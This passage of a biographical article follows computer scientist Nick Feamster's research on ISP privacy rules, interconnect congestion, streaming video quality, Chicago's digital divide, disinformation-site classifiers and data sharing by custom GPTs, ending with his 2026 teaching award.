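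On March 23, 2017, the Senate voted 50–48 to repeal the rule, and the House followed five days later by 215–205, as Chen (2017) reported in *National Journal*. President Trump signed the repeal into law on April 3 as *Public Law 115-22* (2017).

Feamster's reaction to the repeal was calmer than most. In *Dissecting the (Likely) Forthcoming Repeal of the FCC’s Privacy Rulemaking* (2017), on the industry website CircleID, he wrote that headlines about ISPs "now" selling data were wrong, because the rule had never taken effect and nothing had stopped ISPs from doing so before. (A few parts had taken effect, according to *Congress Repeals FCC 2016 Privacy Order via Congressional Review Act*, an advisory from the law firm Kelley Drye.) He worried more about two side effects. The repeal barred the FCC from passing similar rules later, which removed a threat that might have kept ISPs cautious. And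 as long as broadband counted as telecommunications, the FTC had no legal authority over ISPs' privacy practices either, so possibly nobody could regulate them.

He then called privacy "a red herring" compared with the lack of competition. Customers with only one broadband provider can't switch if they object to its practices. He suggested making ISPs share their lines with competitors, as many European countries do, though he noted that few people expected this to happen. In 2018 he and his colleagues also proposed a technical fix for the DNS leak called Oblivious DNS, which splits the work between servers so that no single server has access to both the user's identity and the domain name they requested.

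### Congestion where networks meet

In the same month that he challenged the ISPs' preferred account of privacy, Feamster published data favorable to them in a long dispute over who was to blame for slow video. When Netflix stuttered on Comcast lines, each company could blame the other or the carriers in between. A speed test couldn't settle the dispute, because a test from a home to a distant server crosses several networks and measures only the performance of the whole path. In a post on Freedom to Tinker (2015), the CITP blog, Feamster observed that even Netflix probably knew little about the capacity along the path, since it didn't own the links.

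Interconnects are the links that join an ISP's network to a content company's or a carrier's. For the Interconnection Measurement Project, seven ISPs agreed to supply data on their interconnects: Bright House, Comcast, Cox, Mediacom, Midco, Suddenlink and Time Warner Cable. Together they served about half of US broadband subscribers. Each ISP reported the bytes going in and out and the total capacity for every five-minute interval, grouped by region and by neighboring network, with the neighbor's name removed. The byte counts came from a sample of packets, as few as one in 8,000. On 250 links, Feamster compared the sampled totals with the routers' own counters and found that they typically agreed to within about 2%.

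*A Longitudinal Study of Utilization at Internet Interconnection Points* (Feamster, 2017) covers October 2015 to March 2017. At peak times, the ISPs it studied used roughly half of their total interconnect capacity, and they were adding about 3% more capacity each month, which compounds to over 40% a year. His launch post, *An Unprecedented Look into Utilization at Internet Interconnection Points*, reports that no single ISP used more than 66% of its capacity in the first five months. Some links were much busier. In March 2017, links with about 10% of all capacity had peak utilization above 95%.

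The data rule out a general shortage at these seven companies, but they don't show that any particular customer's video was getting through. If an ISP has two links of equal size, one to a video service at 95% of capacity and one to a cloud company at 5%, total utilization is 50% and the video still stutters every evening. Feamster acknowledged that his figures couldn't establish whether a given neighbor suffered persistent congestion. But his abstract also described the routes as "diverse and substitutable", which is the weak point, because spare capacity on one company's private link usually doesn't help another company.

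He couldn't publish more detailed data because the contracts between ISPs and content companies kept even the existence of some links secret. The participating ISPs had also volunteered during a public dispute, and companies with badly congested links had little reason to join. AT&T and Verizon did not take part. Even with perfect data on how full a link is, nobody could determine from it who should pay to enlarge the link or at what point viewers notice congestion. These limits don't make the data wrong, and the public had no direct measurements of this kind before 2016.

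CableLabs, the cable companies' research laboratory, now runs the project. Its paper *The Interconnection Measurement Project* covers four ISPs from 2018 to 2024 and reports peak use of 28–35% since mid-2021. The paper also mentions that the largest interconnects typically serve a single application, another reason to be careful with totals.

### Content moderation and AI: the 2018 essay

Feamster had some data to work with on the ISPs, but social media platforms offered outsiders far less. In 2018 he attended a workshop at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society on using AI for content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, restrict or keep what its users post. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe were then considering whether to make platforms liable for illegal posts they failed to remove.

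In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Online Content Moderation*, Feamster argued that his own field had helped to mislead regulators. Because engineers had learned to filter spam, regulators assumed that hate speech and copyright violations would be equally easy to filter. Some existing tools reinforced that assumption. A platform can reduce a known video to a digital fingerprint and block matching uploads, though imperfectly. Judging a new post is a different task, because the same words may be a threat, a parody or a quotation.

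Another of his technical objections was that most filters at the time flagged keywords, even though a slur changes meaning when its targets adopt it. Each jurisdiction would also need its own classifier because laws vary. Germany, for example, bans Nazi propaganda, and Spain forbids insulting the king. He concluded that software would sort the cases but a human would probably always remain involved.

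The objection about secrecy concerned access to data. To study spam in 2004, he and Ramachandran had only needed to register a domain and wait. Nobody outside a platform can collect its removal decisions that way, because the platforms held the posts, the algorithms and the outcomes. The largest platforms also shared a database of banned terrorist material that outsiders couldn't inspect, and getting a post out of it looked nearly impossible, even if it had been added by mistake. He also learned at the workshop that organized groups were reporting their opponents' posts in bulk, with Rohingya Muslims among the targets, and that platforms tended to remove reported posts first and were slow to reconsider.

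Large language models have overturned some of this. They read a whole passage in context, so keyword matching is no longer the right standard for judging automated moderation. They also reduce the need for a separate classifier in each country. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla et al., 2025) describes moderation systems in which the model takes the written policy as input, so a platform can change the rules by editing text instead of labeling thousands of new examples and retraining. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open-weight models built for this purpose.

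The change is smaller than it may sound. Palla and colleagues warn that results can change with the structure and formatting of the prompt, and OpenAI acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better. A model also can't settle what counts as hate speech where people disagree about it. Outsiders can now test an open-weight model as much as they like, but they still can't see which posts a platform removed or why, so Feamster's complaint about secrecy has held up better than his account of the technology.

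## The University of Chicago: data science, Internet access and AI, since 2019

Feamster moved to the University of Chicago in July 2019 as Neubauer Professor of Computer Science and faculty director of its Center for Data and Computing (CDAC), which supported data science and AI projects that crossed departments. He said in the university's announcement, *Security, Online Speech, and A Better Web For All*, that he wanted to work more broadly and that the university's other departments and professional schools would make that possible. He had already started working with its medical experts on a new use for data from household devices, which he had mostly treated as a privacy risk. Records of how people eat, sleep and move might also help them live more healthily.

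He later gave a fuller reason to data.org, which funds data science projects with a social purpose. In *Internet Access for All*, he said he had come to think that his field's most urgent questions were about society and policy as well as technology.

Feamster was still running CDAC in January 2021. By May 2022 he was faculty director of research at the Data Science Institute (DSI), which promotes data science research and teaching across the university. His main broadband project began at CDAC and became one of DSI's flagship projects, so the institute seems to have taken over at least some of the center's work. His website lists the DSI post alongside his professorship, the Internet Equity Initiative (which he founded and co-directs) and the Network Operations and Internet Security Lab.

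### Do faster plans improve streaming video?

His first well-known result at Chicago came from a project he had started at Princeton. Around 2016, reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* asked him whether people who pay for faster home Internet get better streaming video. The newspaper published its answer in August 2019 under the headline "The Truth About Faster Internet: It's Not Worth It".

Netflix can measure how well its videos play, but outsiders see only encrypted traffic. As Feamster put it in the University of Chicago's *Prof. Nick Feamster’s Research Drives Wall Street Journal Investigation of Streaming Video*, "we can't see the contents of any of it". The researchers got around this by using the size and timing of the downloads, which encryption doesn't hide. A service cuts each video into short segments and stores each one at several resolutions, and the viewer's player requests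 them in turn. A sharper picture needs more data, so large segments usually mean high resolution.

For *Inferring Streaming Video Quality from Encrypted Traffic* (2019), Schmitt, Bronzino and colleagues trained a model on more than 13,000 video sessions whose resolution and starting time they knew. They then applied it to traffic recorded by small monitoring computers in 66 homes, 60 in the United States and six in France. The recordings covered 216,173 sessions on Netflix, YouTube, Amazon and Twitch between January 2018 and March 2019.

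| Speed of the household's plan (megabits per second) | Homes | Video sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 20 | 92,418 |
| 50 to 100 | 23 | 68,584 |
| 100 to 500 | 19 | 54,119 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 4 | 1,052 |

A faster plan made almost no difference above about 100 megabits per second. The median YouTube video started in under five seconds at every plan speed. Netflix's startup time varied by up to two seconds between plans, but it didn't fall steadily as plans got faster.

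Speed did matter at lower speeds. When the team grouped homes by measured speed instead of the speed they paid for, Netflix started four seconds sooner in the fastest group than in the slowest. Homes on the fastest plans also got about 40% more of their Netflix and YouTube viewing in 1080p (full high definition) than homes on the slowest plans.

The evidence is weakest for the most expensive plans. Only four homes paid for more than 500 megabits per second, and they accounted for less than half a percent of the sessions. The model's highest category was 1080p, so it could not have detected an improvement to 4K. Phones were also common among the devices the team could identify, and they may not be able to use a higher resolution even on a faster connection. The study is a fairly good guide for a household deciding whether to go from 100 to 300 megabits per second, but it is much less useful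 for judging gigabit service or anything other than video.

In 2016 Feamster warned the FCC about how much encrypted traffic could reveal. His group later used encrypted traffic to infer which video service a household was watching and how well the video played. The households had volunteered, but an ISP could use the same method to monitor customers who had not agreed to it.

In 2021 he and Francesco Bronzino, one of the paper's authors, founded NetMicroscope to sell this kind of analysis to companies that run networks. Feamster is chief executive and Bronzino is chief technology officer. The product estimates how well particular applications are working, so operators can fix problems before customers notice. According to the Polsky Center's *NetMicroscope Uses AI to Improve Network Monitoring for a Better Internet Experience*, the company received $200,000 from a university-run investment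 fund. In the same article, Feamster said that computer systems researchers "can convince ourselves we've done something useful", and that having a paying customer tests this in a different way.

### The Internet Equity Initiative

When schools closed in March 2020, more than 100,000 children in Chicago lacked the high-speed connection they needed for online classes. That summer Feamster began working with Nicole Marwell, an urban sociologist at the university's school of social work. According to *Internet disconnect* in the University of Chicago Magazine, Marwell studied how cities get things done but didn't know the technology, while Feamster had spent two decades measuring networks. Their project became the Internet Equity Initiative. In January 2021 data.org gave it $1.2 million.

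They thought the existing data was bad. The FCC's broadband map reported access only by census block, which overstated how many homes had fast service. Speed tests were also biased, because people tend to run them when something is wrong, and people in wealthier neighborhoods run more of them. The University of Chicago's *Mapping and Mitigating the Urban Digital Divide* set out a plan to collect new measurements from thousands of Chicago households, combine them with information on cost and digital skills, and publish the tools for other cities to use. Feamster had worked on the measurement problem since 2010, when he helped the FCC design the tests for its first *Measuring Broadband America* report.

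In May 2022, the initiative opened a public data portal covering 20 cities and released an analysis of Chicago. About 80% of the city's households were online, but the rate varied widely among its 77 community areas. More than a third of homes had no connection in Burnside, West Englewood, Fuller Park, Englewood and West Garfield Park, while over 90% were connected in the Loop, Lincoln Park and Beverly. Connection rates were closely correlated with income, unemployment and race, according to the University of Chicago's *Mapping the digital divide*.

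Three students and a postdoctoral researcher produced these figures from the census and other existing records, not from the initiative's own measurements. The records dated from before the pandemic, so they couldn't reflect Chicago Connected, a program that gives free high-speed service to families with children in public schools. The figures are good evidence of where people were offline, but they don't establish how much of the gap came from price, missing cables or something else.

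For its own measurements, the initiative built Netrics, a small device that plugs into a home router and regularly tests the connection, much as BISmark had. The device doesn't record what people do online. Volunteers in 30 neighborhoods took part in a pilot that began in early 2021. In one comparison, a home in Hyde Park got higher speeds and shorter delays than a home in South Shore with the same service from the same provider.

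Feamster told ABC7 Chicago that people in different neighborhoods who buy the same plan "can actually get very different performance". These two homes did, but any two homes can differ for reasons unrelated to their neighborhoods, and the university's own magazine called the sample too small to support a conclusion. By 2022, the initiative had strong evidence that neighborhoods differed in how many homes were connected, but only weak evidence that they differed in the performance customers got from the same plan.

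Netrics produced a firmer result about home Wi-Fi. In *Measuring the Prevalence of WiFi Bottlenecks in Home Access Networks*, Sharma, Richardson and colleagues (2023) tested the ISP's line and the home Wi-Fi separately. The device at the router measured the ISP's line, while a browser extension on a laptop or other wireless device measured that device's Wi-Fi connection to the router. Over 21 months, they collected 13,581 paired measurements from 52 homes, mostly in the Chicago area.

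Wi-Fi was rarely the bottleneck on lines slower than 100 megabits per second, but it was essentially always the bottleneck on lines faster than 800 megabits, so those customers were paying for speed that their wireless devices couldn't reach. The researchers couldn't tell whether old equipment, thick walls or something else was the cause, because they didn't know which devices people used or where. The finding matters for public spending because Congress authorized $65 billion in 2021 to expand broadband, and a faster cable to the building does little for a family whose Wi-Fi is already the limit.

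### Looking for disinformation without reading it

When he arrived at Chicago, Feamster was also trying to extend his spam research to websites that pose as news outlets. At Georgia Tech he had identified spam by how it traveled rather than by its content. He told the university in 2019 that disinformation was the modern version of the problem and that "the same tricks for detecting unwanted messages work".

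His group published its test of the idea the following year. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, ignored the articles on a site and looked at how its owner had set it up. They used 33 features of three kinds:

- Eighteen concerned the domain name, such as its age, the company that registered it and whether it contained a word like "herald".
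- Nine concerned the site's security certificate, the file that lets a browser confirm which site it has reached and encrypt the connection.
- Six concerned hosting, including which network the site was on and which publishing software it used.

Some of these differ because established publishers spend more. Disinformation sites often used cheap registrars such as Namecheap, while real news organizations more often used companies that serve businesses. Most of the information is available before a site publishes anything, and anyone can collect it without a platform's permission, which avoided the secrecy Feamster had complained about in his 2018 essay on moderation.

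The researchers trained their classifier on 551 disinformation sites, 553 news sites and 555 sites of other kinds. Within this collection, given one disinformation site and one site from either of the other groups, it would rate the disinformation site as more suspicious about 95% of the time.

They then ran the classifier on the live web for five days, and it classified 1,326,151 sites. They checked by hand a random sample of 100 sites that had appeared on Twitter and been labeled disinformation, and found that only about five were disinformation.

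Much of the drop comes from how rare disinformation sites are. If one site in 1,000 spreads disinformation, then 100,000 sites include 100 that do. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 90 disinformation sites and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right. The problem didn't show up in the training collection because a third of its sites were disinformation.

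Another weakness of the collection was that only about 34% of the disinformation sites in the training data were still active, while all the news sites were. Disinformation sites tend not to last, and the team had rebuilt the missing records from web archives and other databases. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to tell dead sites from live ones. Hounsel and colleagues raised this possibility but left it for later work.

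They still considered the live result "sufficient for plausible deployment", since a person could quickly discard the false alarms, and the trial did find two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported. That judgment is reasonable if the system only gives human reviewers a shortlist, but the system would be useless for blocking sites automatically, because about 19 of every 20 sites it blocked would not be disinformation sites.

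So Feamster's 2019 remark was too confident. Some of the spam approach did carry over, since an owner who wants to evade the classifier may have to buy an older domain or pay for better hosting, and dropping "news" from the name could make the site less convincing. But spam was a large share of all email, which kept false alarms few relative to the spam caught. Sending bulk mail from hijacked computers is also itself a sign of abuse, while an honest local paper may use cheap hosting too. The classifier's most useful single feature, a news-related word in the domain name, is common to real and fake news sites.

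Feamster has since returned to content moderation, and his University of Chicago profile lists a 2024 study of how moderation policies vary across the top online platforms. Outsiders can compare written policies without a platform's help, although the policies don't show how consistently each platform applies them.

### What custom versions of ChatGPT pass on

In 2024 Feamster won a Google Privacy Faculty Award to study a newer way that users lose control of their personal data. He is working on the project with doctoral student Synthia Wang, and with Nina Taft and Sai Teja Peddinti of Google.

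Their case study is the custom GPT, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular job, such as planning trips or giving financial advice. Its maker can connect it to an outside company's service. If a user asks a travel GPT to find a hotel, it may send a request to a booking company, which can include details the user typed earlier in the conversation. The booking company then has the data, even though the user thinks of this as talking to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's privacy policy may not govern what that company does with it. Feamster told the University of Chicago that many people "are likely not even aware" of this sharing.

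In the first part of the project, the researchers build custom GPTs, some harmless and some designed to misbehave. They also control the outside service these GPTs contact, so they can record what information reaches it. They use scripted conversations and invented users, so no real person's data is at risk. They are also testing whether a wrapper, a layer of software around the GPT, can remove personal details before anything is sent. In the second part, they use surveys and controlled experiments to find out what people believe happens to their data and whether a notice changes how much they trust the system.

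Google is paying for research on a competitor's product, and two Google employees are on the team. This is a reason to run the same tests on Google's Gemini, which also connects to outside services.

Other researchers have since measured how common the practice is. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found that 109 of 500 sampled GPTs relied on outside services. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) examined 1,568 GPTs that offered such services and found that 738 of them, or 47%, collected information from the conversation. One GPT that made online résumés asked for the user's preferred password, even though the outside server generated its own. People often reuse passwords, so such a request can put their other accounts at risk. The study relied partly on a language model to find unnecessary collection. When the researchers checked 18 GPTs by hand, they confirmed the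 problem in eight and found that the model had wrongly flagged four. They couldn't test most of the others because the outside service didn't respond.

Wang and Feamster have also continued Feamster's earlier work on household devices. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2025 paper they wrote with Lan Gao and Marshini Chetty on the privacy concerns of people who share a smart TV.

### AI in the classroom and the Quantrell award

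According to his department's summary of his views, Feamster recommends using AI for learning, creativity and productivity, but warns that people who rely on it too much may stop thinking critically. He expects intuition, adaptability and the ability to use AI skeptically to matter more in future jobs.

In 2026 Feamster received a Quantrell Award, which the university believes is the oldest prize for undergraduate teaching in the United States. He told the University of Chicago that he treats a class as a simulation of the world students will enter when they leave. He likes to build a course around an open-ended question and let the students shape the discussion. He applies the same idea to his exams, because at work, he said, you "turn to your friend or colleague and ask for help" with a hard problem.

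He also plans for students who will never work in computing, asking himself what someone who won't be doing this in a year should still remember. A student who nominated him for the teaching award wrote that the class felt "less like a traditional lecture and more like a shared effort". Feamster, who by then had been winning research prizes for 25 years, called the award "probably the honor of my life".
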